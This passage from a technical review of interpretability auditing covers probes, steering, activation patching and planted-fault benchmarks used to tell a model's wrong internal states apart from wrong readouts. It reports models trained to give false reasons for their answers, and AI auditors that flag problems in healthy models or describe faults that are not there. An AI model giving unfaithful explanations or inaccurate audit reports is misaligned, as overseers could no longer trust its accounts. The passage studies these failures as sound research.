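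They think the intervention was in the wrong place. A strand forms by pairing with another strand, and Boltz-1 keeps a separate record for pairs of residues. In the part of the model they edited, information flows from the pair record to the record for single residues, but not back. Other researchers have produced paired strands in Boltz-1 by editing the pair record. The strand result therefore shows that editing this direction at these sites does not produce strands, but the model may still use information about strands.

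Removing directions was even less conclusive. When the researchers set each residue's helix component to its average value, the share of helix changed by at most 0.4 points. But in a related test, a more flexible classifier could still recover the labels after a stronger form of removal, so later parts of the model may also have used the information that remained.

Munigety's name features have a real but small effect. In a dictionary of 1,024 features for GPT-2, each of 16 names had a feature that fired strongly when that name was the right answer and weakly when it was the other name in the sentence. Removing one of the ten most selective features lowered the model's lead for the right name by about 0.7, from about 3.8, on the relevant sentences and had almost no effect on the others. With 15 features removed at once, the model was still correct on 98% of sentences.

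Munigety concludes that the model has redundant ways of finding the name. The 98% is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the ten most selective features each belonged to a different name. For a sentence whose answer is "Mary", removing the features for Tom and Jane should make little difference. If removing a name's feature causes a loss of 0.7 when that name is the answer, and the ten features cover ten of the 16 names, the expected average loss is about 0.4, which is what Munigety observed. A better test of redundancy would be to remove every feature that carries "Mary" and measure the effect only on sentences whose answer is "Mary".

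The effect of removing a feature also depended on wording. When Munigety rephrased the sentences ("it was Tom who handed a book to"), the features still fired strongly, but the average effect fell from 0.89 to 0.42. For the name Sid, it fell from 0.85 to 0.08. An auditor should therefore intervene on the disputed input itself rather than rely on results from a different phrasing.

### Labels that hold at only one strength

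Steering a feature at only one strength can seem to confirm a label that fails at other strengths. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied a Gemma-2 feature labelled as an AI disclaimer, such as a chatbot's statement that it has no feelings. Without steering, 97% of the model's answers to introspective questions contained a disclaimer. Moderate negative steering reduced this to 61%, which seems to fit the label, but it also made the model use a collective "we" in every answer, up from 6%. The text was as varied as usual, so the model's output had not broken down. The label describes the texts that activate the feature, but only part of the effect of steering it.

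A similar feature in Qwen replaced the disclaimers with a contemplative style, but only 12 of 96 outputs at that strength were free of heavy repetition. The researchers screened the 50 features most closely associated with Qwen's answers to introspective questions and found no other clear change of this kind, though they caution that Qwen's text had usually begun to break down at the strengths where one might have appeared. The study therefore shows that such labels exist, but not how common they are.

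They also steered several features together. Suppressing any one of three Qwen features at a moderate strength left the model's recipes and car-repair instructions intact. When they suppressed all three at that strength, the model wrote text laid out like a recipe but with meaningless codes in place of some of the content, such as "Primary Ingredient: Tomato Vc. 100+".

Suppressing the three features together changed the activity more than suppressing any one of them, so the researchers compared it with equally large changes in random directions. The meaningless codes appeared in 7 of 72 outputs after joint suppression, 6 of 2,400 after the random changes, and none of 360 after suppression of other sets of three features at a matched strength. Outputs in that last group often broke down in other ways, however. The three original features therefore have a joint effect that testing them separately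 would have missed.

### Responsibility and error are separate findings

A well-controlled intervention can establish that an activation caused an output, but whether the activation was wrong still depends on the standard chosen beforehand. In the humorous cookbook, for instance, removing the "legal text" feature might stop the model from adding a pointless legal warning, even though the feature was right by the publisher's specification. An intervention also cannot settle whether the face-matching network's intermediate state was false, as under algorithm M, or true, as under M\*.

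The auditor should therefore record the two findings separately, for instance as "removing the activation changed the answer from 'contract' to 'recipe'" and "the passage contains no contract language under the written definition". The auditor should call the activation a harmful misrepresentation only if both findings hold.

### When the output does not change

If an intervention has no effect, the feature may still have contributed to the error. Another feature may carry the same content, as the joint suppression in Qwen suggests. The edit may be made where it cannot affect the relevant part of the model, as with Boltz-1's strands. Later layers may also cancel the edit. Jedryszek and colleagues found that adding the helix direction at the first layer raised the share of helix by only 0.2 points, compared with 3.9 at the last layer, although the edits were similar in size relative to the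 model's activity.

The test may also be too small to detect an effect. If the model samples its answers at random and the wrong answer persists in all 20 runs with the intervention, the intervention could still correct it up to 14% of the time (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). Measuring the change in the scores for "contract" and "recipe" is more sensitive than checking whether the answer changes.

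An auditor can make a null result more informative by running the same intervention on an input where it should change the output. For the two passages left by the audit, the auditor would first remove the "legal text" feature while the model answers a question about a lease. If the answer doesn't change, the method may be unable to detect the feature's influence, and the null result for the passages is uninformative. If the answer does change, the auditor can then remove the feature on the two passages, both alone and together with any other features that carry legal content. If the outputs still stay the same, the false activations probably had little effect on those outputs, though they might affect others.

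## Separating a wrong internal state from a wrong use of a right one

When a model gives a wrong answer, an auditor can compare the answer with the truth according to the reference standard and with the state that a probe or feature decodes from the model's activity. This gives a first idea of where the error arose.

| Decoded state | Answer | What the combination suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | No error |
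| Wrong | Wrong | A misrepresentation that the model used |
| Wrong | Right | A decoding mistake, or a state that the model did not use |
| Right | Wrong | A readout error |

The relevant state may also be missing. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) describes language models that must recall two numbers and add them without writing out the steps. When the answer is wrong, the two numbers usually still show up in the model's activity, but their sum does not. The sum shows up 10 to 16 times more often when the answer is right. An auditor who decoded only the two numbers would find them correct and report a readout error, although the model never formed the sum. The auditor should therefore also decode the state closest to the answer.

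### Why yes-or-no properties are weak evidence

Suppose a model judges whether 1,000 statements are true. Its answers are wrong 20% of the time, and a probe for truth is wrong 10% of the time. If the two kinds of mistake have nothing to do with each other, the expected counts are:

| | Answer right | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Decoded state right | 720 | 180 |
| Decoded state wrong | 80 | 20 |

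In all 20 cases where both are wrong, the state and the answer agree because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so their agreement is no evidence that the state caused the answer. The 180 cases in the top right, which look like readout errors, would also occur if the probe and the answer were unrelated. Only counts that differ from these would be evidence of a link. For example, 60 cases in the bottom right instead of 20 would indicate some link, though it might just be that the same difficult statements cause errors in both.

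A property with several values allows a better test. Suppose a model counts the items in lists, and the auditor collects 100 lists, each with 11 items, for which both the decoded count and the model's answer are wrong.

| Decoded count | Answer 10 | Answer 12 | Answer 13 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24 | 4 | 2 | 30 |
| 12 | 5 | 43 | 2 | 50 |
| 13 | 1 | 3 | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 30 | 50 | 20 | 100 |

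The internal state and the model's answer give the same wrong number on 24 + 43 + 16 = 83 lists. Given the totals, the expected number of such matches by chance is 9 + 25 + 4 = 38. The 45 extra matches are much stronger evidence that the model used a wrong count, because they show that the state predicts which mistake the model makes.

The agreement expected by chance has to be calculated from how often the probe and the model each give each answer, because models often repeat the same few wrong answers. In *RepProbe* (2026), models that count repeated actions in videos tend to answer with a small set of numbers. If the probe and the model both answered 12 unusually often, they would often agree even if their answers were unrelated.

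Even an excess of matches can have other explanations. A list containing "ice cream" might lead both the probe and the model to count one item too many, or the probe may have picked up the answer the model was about to give. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) shows that both the correct result and the model's output can be decoded from its activity, even when they differ. A safer test is therefore to decode the count before the model begins to form its answer, then copy a "12" state into another list and check whether the answer becomes 12.

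### Right counts, wrong answers

Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, gave seven chat models 520 lists of 3 to 15 common words. The models answered correctly for 30% to 89% of the lists, while linear probes on their activity recovered the true count for 92% to 98%. For OLMo 2, the probe was right and the model wrong on 66.5% of the lists. This is not strong evidence of readout errors, because unrelated mistakes would produce almost the same figure: the probe's accuracy multiplied by the model's error rate is 67.1%.

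The lists that the models got wrong provide better evidence. On these lists, the probes still decoded the true count 85% to 96% of the time, while always guessing the most common count would have been right at most 26% of the time. A second set of probes, trained to predict the models' own answers from the same activity, was right only 40% to 76% of the time. The correct count was therefore easier to decode than the model's wrong answer. This difference was clearest for Qwen and weaker for OLMo and Llama, whose wrong answers were concentrated on fewer numbers.

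A few errors may still have come from a wrong count. Qwen 2.5-32B answered 154 lists wrongly, and its probe decoded the right count for 131 of them. For the other 23, an auditor would compare the decoded number with the model's answer, as in the table above.

Models that make the same readout error may need different repairs. Qwen and Gemma 2-27B often gave a nearby even number for lists of odd length. Reversing and halving the output of one late component corrected 20% to 25% of these errors in two Qwen models, but only 5.5% in Gemma. In a wider test on Qwen, the same change corrected 84 wrong answers but made 182 correct ones wrong.

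Some readout errors come only from a badly placed threshold. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a small language model whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A probe ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one in 96% of pairs. The difference between the model's own scores for "yes" and "no" did so in 89%, so most of the information had reached the output, but the "yes" score was always higher. Shifting the threshold by a fixed amount raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

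The auditor should therefore check the answer scores before concluding that a model does not use what it represents. If the scores rank the cases well, the error comes from the threshold. If the probe ranks them well but the scores do not, the information is lost on the way to the output. If neither ranks them well, the model may not have the information. For example, when Villuri and colleagues asked about positions at the end of long paths through a grid, the probe reached 58% and the scores 54%.

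### Judging authorship and negation

A misplaced threshold cannot explain why a model ranks cases in the wrong order. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found such reversals in six openly available base models and in the versions further trained as assistants. In the first task, the models judged whether a person or an AI had written each of 300 short chat messages, 103 newspaper segments and 238 textbook summaries, all in German and of known authorship.

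Laubrock used d′ ("d-prime") to measure how well probes and answers separated AI texts from human texts. d′ is the distance between the two classes' typical scores, in units of their spread. It is zero at chance, negative if the ranking is reversed, and doesn't depend on the threshold for calling a text AI. At a d′ of 1, an AI text gets a higher "AI" score than a human text in about 76% of pairs.

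The probes' median d′ was 1.35 for the chats, 2.66 for the newspaper segments and 3.70 for the textbook summaries. The d′ values for the models' answers were mostly near zero, and many were negative. Gemma 3 12B's answers on the chats had a d′ of −0.36 as a base model and −0.81 after post-training. Over all six model families, post-training lowered the answers' d′ by 0.34 on average (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56), and d′ fell in 14 of 18 comparisons.

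A classifier that used only word frequencies reached a d′ of 1.73 on the chats, better than the typical probe. Any network that retains the words of a text also retains these clues to who wrote it, so the probes' success does not show that the models had inferred who wrote the texts.

The auditor's choice of probe also matters. When Laubrock trained a probe on the newspaper segments and applied it to the chats, it ranked human chats as more AI-like than AI chats in the Gemma and Qwen models. Features that mark AI writing in the news evidently mark human writing in the chats. If a model's answers about the chats follow the news pattern, the model will appear to ignore a correct state when the auditor uses a chat probe, and to use a false one when the auditor uses a news probe.

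A training experiment shows how to choose between these descriptions. Laubrock trained the OLMo 2 base model on a sample of ordinary conversations plus 1,994 correctly labelled judgements of news texts. Its answers improved on newspapers and textbooks but fell to a d′ of −0.58 on the chats, where a chat probe still reached 1.32. The scores of a news probe, fitted to the base model before this training, had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the trained model's answers to the individual chats, compared with 0.04 after training with random labels. With the correct labels, the correlation was also high within the human messages (0.70) and within the AI messages (0.63), so it does not arise just because both scores separate the classes. These results suggest that the answers followed the news pattern, which was the wrong one for chats. Graded scores thus overcome the limit of a yes-or-no property,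 as several values do.

The second task was to judge negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." This time, post-training repaired several models' answers. With 748 pairs of statements, the highest possible d′ is 4.54.

| Model | Probe, base model | Answers, base model | Answers, post-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
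| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |

The two Gemma base models put less than a third of their probability on "True" and "False", so their figures are less reliable. Even without them, Apertus and OLMo 2 look like clear cases of readout error, because the truth is perfectly decodable but the answers don't reflect it.

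Laubrock trained another probe on simple statements ("The city of Bokaro is in India"). On negated statements, its d′ was −1.43 in the Apertus base model and −1.28 in OLMo 2. It had apparently learned to detect whether the city and country belong together, regardless of the word "not". The base models' answers may have followed the state it detected, but Laubrock did not check this for individual statements.

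### Where post-training changed the judgement

Laubrock used stitching and patching to locate the change. Stitching joins the lower layers of a base model to the upper layers of the version produced by the first stage of post-training, or the reverse. Patching copies activity between the two models at chosen words and layers.

Post-training seems to have changed more than how the model puts a finished judgement about authorship into words. If it had changed only that, the upper layers would have decided the result, but the early layers clearly mattered. On the textbook summaries, the Apertus base model had a d′ of 0.43 and the post-trained version had −0.04. A hybrid with the base model's first 8 layers and the post-trained version's other 24 scored 0.59, and the opposite hybrid scored −0.50. Both hybrids fall outside the range of the two originals, so stitching also has effects of its own.

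When activations were patched between the two versions at layer 16 of 32, exchanging those at the words of the summary changed almost nothing. Exchanging those at the words after the summary, which contain the question and the cue for the answer, transferred the whole difference in both Apertus and OLMo 2. So by the middle of the network, the two versions differed in how they used the text to answer. In lower layers, activations at the summary also carried part of the difference in Apertus, but none in OLMo 2.

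The two models differed on negated statements. In Apertus, copying the trained version's activity at the statement into the base model transferred at most 23% of the repair, while copying it at the words after the statement transferred 96% at layer 10. In OLMo 2, copying the activity at the statement alone transferred 82% at layer 12, and the base model's own upper layers then classified the statement correctly.

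Comparing truth, state and answer pointed to the same fault in both models, but patching did not. The OLMo 2 base model could use a good representation of a negated statement when given one. Its own representation contained the truth in a form that a probe could decode but its later layers mostly could not. Developers who called this a readout error would look for the fault in the wrong part of the model.

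### Wrong boards and illegal moves

Board games suit this comparison because an error in a model's internal representation of the board predicts particular illegal moves. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from Othello. Its training data included neither the board nor the rules. After training on random legal games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

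A non-linear probe decoded whether each square on the Othello board was black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%, compared with 26.2% on an untrained network. Linear probes had error rates above 20%. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports that Neel Nanda and colleagues later got below 10% with linear probes by decoding whether a disc belonged to the player about to move instead of decoding its colour.

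Li and colleagues then adjusted the model's activity until the probe's output changed for one square, and checked whether the predicted moves were legal on the altered board. The predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors per position, against 2.68 without the adjustment. On boards that no legal game can reach, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59. This second result is particularly strong because those boards could not have appeared in the training data. The researchers had to repeat the adjustment at each later layer because the next layer could undo a single change.

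This shows that a false board can cause illegal moves, but not whether the model's own illegal moves arise that way. One could test this by checking whether a move that is illegal on the real board is legal on the decoded one.

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, made this check with 24 small chess models. An opponent played only legal moves, chosen to make the decoded board as wrong as possible, and won if the model replied with an illegal move. It won 53% to 90% of the test games against the 12 models trained on random games. But an opponent that picked legal moves at random won more often against every one of those models, in 67% to 98% of games, so corrupting the decoded board was evidently not what made the models fail.

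In models trained on the largest datasets, only 2% to 19% of the illegal moves were legal on the decoded board, so the board was usually accurate enough to rule out the move the model made. Balogh and Jelasity also found that changes to the last layer that would improve the decoded board were almost unrelated to changes that would improve the next move. They conclude that the decoded board has no causal role in most of the models.

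That claim is stronger than the evidence allows. Their probes read only the last layer, where the board could be left over from calculations that earlier layers had already used. They also changed the moves in the game, whereas Li and colleagues had changed the board inside the model. In models trained on 500,000 games, 26% to 58% of the illegal moves were legal on the decoded board. A decoded board that is wrong on a few squares would permit few illegal moves by chance, so some of these errors may well come from a false board. Checking the illegal moves against decoded boards from other games would give the missing baseline for how often such matches occur by chance.

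Information about legality can also be present without affecting the move. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) trained linear probes on Othello-GPT that separate legal from illegal moves and distinguish three ways of breaking the rules, such as playing on an occupied square. They also detected illegal moves from changes in how far the model's activity shifts between turns. This method ranked an illegal move above a legal one in about 68% of pairs, or 75% with the best sparse autoencoder. It uses activity from the suspect move and the three after it, so it can't show that the model had the information when it chose the move. Cao and colleagues leave the question of cause to later work.

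### Information the model never uses

The chess results illustrate a general objection to the comparison. A probe can find information that the model doesn't use to produce its answer, and then the probe's reading, whether right or wrong, is not evidence about the error.

Huang and Chang (2025) give an example in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*. They trained an image model to count black shapes, then took an image with two shapes and a copy with one shape removed. The model processes an image in small squares and collects its answer in a separate summary position. In the last layers, probes read the count from the shapes' squares with over 90% accuracy, but copying activity between the two images at those squares did not change the answer. In the middle layers, the probes did much worse, yet copying the activity of the shape that was in both images changed the answer from 1 to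 2. At the summary position, probes could read the count by the middle layers, but copying the activity there affected the answer only in the last layers.

Suppose this model miscounts because the summary position, which its answer depends on, holds a wrong number. An auditor might still decode the right number from the shapes' squares in the last layer. The table at the start of the section would then wrongly suggest a readout error, because the auditor decoded a state the model doesn't use and missed the wrong number at the summary position.

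Reading more of the model's activity does not separate a wrong internal state from a wrong use of a right one. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) breaks probes down into dictionary features and finds that many of the features the probes rely on have little influence on the model's behaviour, while a smaller set affects both the probes and the behaviour. In *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026), probes on models that process images and text identify which items belong to the correct solution better than they predict whether the model will answer correctly.

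Before including a state in the comparison, the auditor should intervene on it to test whether the model uses it, in line with Harding's criterion of use. The tests should begin with inputs the model gets right. For example, the auditor can copy a "three" state into the model's processing of an image with two shapes. If the answer changes to 3, the model ordinarily uses the state at that place, and finding the correct state there on a failed input is good evidence of a readout error. If the answer never changes, the auditor should look for the state elsewhere.

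A model may call a lease "a recipe" even though its "legal text" feature fires strongly. After this check, the auditor can copy the model's activity at the answer position from a run on a lease it classifies correctly into the failed run, one layer at a time. If copying at layer 10 has no effect but copying at layer 14 corrects the answer, information added between those layers probably spoils the judgement.

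The auditor should let the model finish its answer before counting it as corrected. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) studied cases where a model answered wrongly although the right answer was decodable. In most of their models, raising the right answer's score to its usual level made the model choose the correct first token more than half the time, but most full answers were still wrong.

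## Testing the procedure on models whose correct features are known

After completing all the checks, an auditor reaches a verdict, such as "the model represented this recipe as legal text". Nobody can tell whether that verdict is right for an ordinary language model, because there is no known correct description of the model's internal states to compare it with. Researchers therefore build data or models for which they know the correct internal variables, or the rule that determines the output, before the audit begins. They do this in four main ways.

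| Setting | What researchers know | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic activity | Every feature's direction, and when it is present | A network that could make errors or produce an output |
| Toy network | The input features and all the weights | The scale and complexity of a real model |
| Planted decision rule | Which parts of the input fix the output | How the network represents them internally |
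| Supervised dictionary | The relevant content of every sentence | Proof that the model uses the same properties |

### Synthetic activity

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates synthetic activations without a network. It gives each of 16,384 features a random direction in a 768-dimensional space, chooses which features are present in each sample (34 on average), and adds up their directions. To make the data more realistic, it makes some features much rarer than others and arranges 10,880 of the features in trees, where a feature can be present only if its parent is, just as "golden retriever" requires "dog".

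Since there is no network, there are no model errors. Any disagreement between a dictionary feature and the true feature it matches best is an artefact, and an auditor who attributes it to the model is wrong. Such disagreements were common even in the best dictionaries, which had an average F1 of about 0.88. Supervised probes for the 4,096 most common features averaged 0.974, but at their average precision and recall, a probe for a feature present in 1,000 samples would still miss about 32 of them and fire falsely on about 20 others. A disagreement between a probe and a dictionary feature is therefore good evidence of an artefact, but not proof.

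The dictionaries had only 4,096 features, a quarter of the true number, so some mixing was unavoidable. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this size because dictionaries for real language models are probably too small as well. Letting more features be active at once reduced missed activations but increased false ones. The design that reconstructed the activity most accurately had some of the worst features, much as in the earlier toy experiment on sparsity settings and in Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic test. Chanin has used the same data to check whether popular benchmark scores rise with a dictionary's true quality.

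### Matches that never fire

A toy network has an output, so researchers can also test features by intervention. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained a network to compress 32 input features into 8 units and reconstruct them. The network dropped the 10 least important features and represented the other 22 well. Bal then trained two dictionaries on the 8 units, a good one with 4 features active at a time and a deliberately poor one with 13.

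For each of the 22 true features, Bal found the dictionary feature with the most similar direction, ignoring its sign, and counted a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 as a recovery. Bal then presented 500 inputs containing only the true feature and removed the matching dictionary feature. Bal called a match inert if it never fired on those inputs, because removing it could not change anything.

| Run | Dictionary | Matches tested | Inert |
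|---|---|---|---|
| First | Good | 22, all above 0.90 | 2 (9%) |
| First | Poor | 22, most below 0.90 | 17 (77%) |
| Repeat with fixed settings | Good | 22, all above 0.90 | 2 (9%) |
| Repeat with fixed settings | Poor | 18, all above 0.90 | 3 (17%) |

The abstract describes the 77% as a share of features that passed the 0.90 bar, but only one of those 17 inert matches did. The figures that fit that description are the 9% and 17% from the repeat, and these are unstable. About 11% of the true features had a match above the bar in the poor dictionary in the first run, compared with 18 of 22 (82%) in the repeat. Bal attributes the changed counts to numerical details of training that led to different weights.

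All five inert matches in the repeat have the same explanation. The network stored some pairs of features in opposite directions along one line, and the dictionary learned a single feature for each line. The learned feature fired for only one member of the pair, although its direction matched both almost perfectly when the sign was ignored. A comparison that kept the sign would have rejected all five matches. Steering one of these features to a negative value still strongly and selectively raised the output for the true feature on which it never fired, so an auditor who tested it only by steering would have mistaken it for a good detector.

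Bal also tested 83 concepts on a published dictionary for GPT-2, using a lower bar of 0.5. Only seven concepts had a match above the bar, and one of those matches was inert. With so few cases, the true share of inert matches could be anywhere from about 3% to 51%. This small study by one researcher is more useful for showing how a match can fail than for estimating how often it does.

### Planted decision trees

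In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 copies of a real language model, Gemma-2-2B, to answer yes-or-no questions according to randomly generated decision trees. One set of models decides whether to buy a car, given ten fields such as its price, colour and condition. A tree of depth 2 might approve a used car under $20,000 and a new one under $50,000. The deepest trees use four fields.

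An interpretability tool can seem useful even when it only recovers information the model would output if prompted. Zhong and colleagues therefore trained a third of the models to output the true reasons for their answers, a third to output false reasons that cite irrelevant fields, and a third to output no reasons. For each model, an agent received ten inputs with the model's answers and, in most conditions, the output of one tool. One language model wrote a rule, and another used it to predict the trained model's answers to 90 new inputs.

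To test whether a field mattered, the researchers redrew its value 10,000 times while keeping the other nine fields fixed. They counted the field as relevant if the model's output changed more than 1% of the time. They ran this test on the trained model, which only had to match its tree on more than 95% of inputs. The test could therefore detect a dependence on a field that the tree doesn't use, which a list of relevant fields copied from the tree would miss.

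The table shows the average percentage of answers predicted correctly. The last column shows the F1 score for naming the relevant fields when models gave no reasons.

| Extra information | No reasons | True reasons | False reasons | Field F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 | 61.6 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 | 65.7 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 | 78.4 |
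| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 | 73.6 |
| Dictionary features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 | 63.2 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 | 60.2 |

Gradients measure how sensitive the answer is to a small change in each word, and relevance patching refines this idea. Only these two methods consistently did better than using the ten examples alone. Part of their advantage could have come from using the examples better, since a simple program that knew the rule was a decision tree, but had no access to the model's internals, reached 77.1% on models that gave no reasons.

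Deeper trees were much harder. These are the precision and recall for relevant fields, in percent, on models that gave no reasons:

| | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching, precision | 98.1 | 93.9 | 85.7 | 80.8 |
| Relevance patching, recall | 100.0 | 90.0 | 60.6 | 46.2 |
| Dictionary features, precision | 90.3 | 74.5 | 59.9 | 53.2 |
| Dictionary features, recall | 95.0 | 73.3 | 47.2 | 31.8 |
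| No tool, precision | 91.4 | 78.7 | 56.0 | 50.1 |
| No tool, recall | 95.0 | 75.4 | 39.4 | 27.5 |

When the agent used relevance patching at depth 4, most of the fields it named were relevant, but it missed more than half of the relevant fields. An auditor could take a field's presence on such a list as evidence that the field matters, but couldn't rule out unlisted fields. Dictionary features helped little. Naming fields at random would give a precision of about 40%, since four of the ten fields were relevant.

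The dictionary features may have been accurate but unhelpful. A feature for BMW cars fires on every BMW, whether or not the brand affects the decision. When Zhong and colleagues scored each field by the dictionary features that mentioned it, the scores separated relevant from irrelevant fields no better than chance. The result is therefore evidence about whether tools can show what a model uses, but not about whether auditors can recognise a false activation, because the researchers didn't plant any.

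### Supervised dictionaries for a known task

In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) built reference features for a task that GPT-2 had learned by itself. This was the name task from Munigety's study, in which the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". Earlier research had traced how GPT-2 does this and found three important properties: the name that is the answer, the name that is repeated, and which of the two comes first.

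The reference feature for each value of a property is a difference between two averages. For sentences whose answer is "Mary", it is

$$\mathbf{u}_{\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{a} \mid \text{answer} = \text{Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{a}]$$

where **a** is the activity at one place in the model and 𝔼 means the average over sentences. If the activity averages (2, 1) over all sentences and (3, 1) over those answered "Mary", the Mary feature is (1, 0). Adding the overall average and a sentence's three reference features gives an approximation of its activity. To change the answer from Mary to John, one subtracts the Mary feature and adds the John feature.

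Makelov and colleagues compared sparse autoencoders with these reference features in three ways.

- **Approximation:** They replaced the model's activity with the reconstruction and checked whether it still preferred the right name. They also removed the reconstruction and checked whether the preference disappeared. Dictionaries trained on sentences from the task did well on both tests, but dictionaries trained on general web text did not.
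- **Control:** They changed one property by removing one dictionary feature and adding another, then checked whether the model's next word matched the result of copying in activity from a sentence that really had the new property. The standard design was much worse than the reference features. Top-*k* dictionaries came close, especially when the researchers could choose the best features for each edit without regard to what they seemed to mean.
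- **Interpretability:** Many dictionary features matched a recognisable set of sentences, such as those answered "Mary", with an F1 above 0.8. This part was exploratory, and the researchers picked the best-fitting description for each feature from a large set, which favours high scores.

The good control result comes from favourable conditions. The Top-*k* dictionaries were trained only on sentences from the task and used three features at a time, the same number as the reference. An auditor usually has a dictionary trained on general text, and dictionaries of that kind did worse.

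Researchers assign the reference feature "Mary" based on the sentence, so it is what the model should represent, which may not be what the model actually represents. If GPT-2 mistook John for the answer, the reference feature would still be "Mary". Researchers can use supervised dictionaries to show that a dictionary feature doesn't match the correct content, but an auditor still has to find out whether the model's own representation was wrong too.

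### The missing experiment

None of these tests measures how well an auditor can tell which of several kinds of fault is responsible. That would require planting false activations in a model, mixing them with label errors and dictionary artefacts, and counting how often auditors name the right cause. As of early December 2026, no published study seems to have done this, although one may have escaped notice. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* sorted 100 apparent failures by cause, but by human judgement, with no known causes to check against.

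*Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) tested part of the problem by using an automatic method to look for wrong labels in datasets whose true classes were known. For the typical dataset, the method proposed the true class for 73% of the wrong labels. Once the model had learned the wrong labels, looking for labels that disagreed with its predictions found at most 7% of them. An auditor should therefore not rely on a model's predictions to expose errors in its training data.

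The closest study to the full experiment is Nusrat and Nusrat's *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (2026). They trained small networks to screen radiotherapy requests against four written rules and planted a flaw in 18 of them. In some, no training example broke one of the rules by itself, so the network ignored that rule. Claude Opus 5.5, given only the rules and the weights, named the broken rule in 16 of the 18. But it cleared only two of five healthy networks without being pressed for an answer. An auditor that finds most faults but often fails to clear healthy models is of limited use for deciding whether an apparent error is real.

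Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, found a similar imbalance. GPT-6 Astra, which could see only the models' predictions, found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits, but it also reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 audits of clean models. Of its 1,089 checkable reports, 60% failed a check fixed in advance, mostly because the effect was real but smaller than the check required. About 15% described something the researchers couldn't find in the model at all.

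In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained a network on records that omitted some deaths in one group of patients. The auditor found the affected group in all six attempts, and access to the weights gave it no advantage over queries. This case shows why the experiment must specify where a label error occurs. Wrong labels in the training data can give the model a real fault, while the same labels in the auditor's reference data would make a sound model look faulty.

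A full experiment could use a small language model with a direction for legal text that interventions have confirmed it uses. The researchers would prepare 40 cases of each kind:

| Cause | How to create it |
|---|---|
| Misrepresentation | Add a neuron that detects a harmless word, such as "tablespoon", and writes the legal direction |
| Readout error | Leave the legal direction alone and alter a later layer that uses it |
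| Wrong label | Call a feature for numbered instructions "legal text" |
| Wrong reference data | Mark some contracts as recipes |
| Dictionary artefact | Train a dictionary with too few active features, and keep false activations where the legal direction itself is inactive |
| No fault | Include unusual but correct activations, such as a recipe with a copyright notice |

The auditors would not know how many cases of each kind there were, and could answer "cannot tell". Some cases should combine two faults. The planted faults should vary in strength, since the only flaw GPT-6 Astra missed was the smallest of its kind. Comparing the auditors' results with those of a second group, who have access only to inputs and outputs, would show how much the internal evidence adds.

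Before the audit, the researchers would have to confirm that each planted fault takes effect and that the healthy cases are actually healthy. Nusrat and Nusrat had to discard three networks they had intended to be healthy because each made thousands of errors on test requests. The 40 cases of each kind should also come from different planted faults, not from 40 texts that trigger the same one. In Liu and Yang's audits of the clinical models, the three attempts on each model always agreed, so the 72 audits provided only about as much evidence as 24 independent ones.

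Suppose auditors correctly identify 34 of the 40 misrepresentations, or 85% (95% confidence interval 71% to 93%), and wrongly report misrepresentation in 20 of the other 200 cases. Then 34 of their 54 verdicts of misrepresentation are right, or 63%, but that figure depends on the mix of causes, which the researchers chose. If misrepresentations made up only a tenth of apparent errors in practice, the same auditors would be right in about 49% of such verdicts. The results should therefore include the rate of each verdict for each true cause, so that others can apply them to a different mix.

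### Whether planted cases resemble natural ones

Good results on planted faults may not carry over to natural errors, because a planted rule can be much cleaner than a learned one. Pando's trees use a few named fields, whereas a natural error may depend on several vague properties at once. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) looked for dictionary features that affect wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. Of the 55 features that passed its tests, 26 still carried a tag for an artefact or a semantic cue, and editing the features rarely changed the answer. A procedure that can separate six clearly defined causes might do badly on features like these.

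Zhong and colleagues, like Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, argue that failures are more informative than successes, since a method that fails in a simple setting is unlikely to succeed in a harder one. This is a good reason to distrust a method that fails, provided the artificial setting is easier in the ways that matter. Random directions, for example, may be harder to separate than those in a trained network, which can arrange features that occur together so that they interfere less. The dictionaries in Pando came from the original Gemma model, not from the copies with planted rules, which may have put them at a disadvantage, but mixing general text into the training of the copies did not help.

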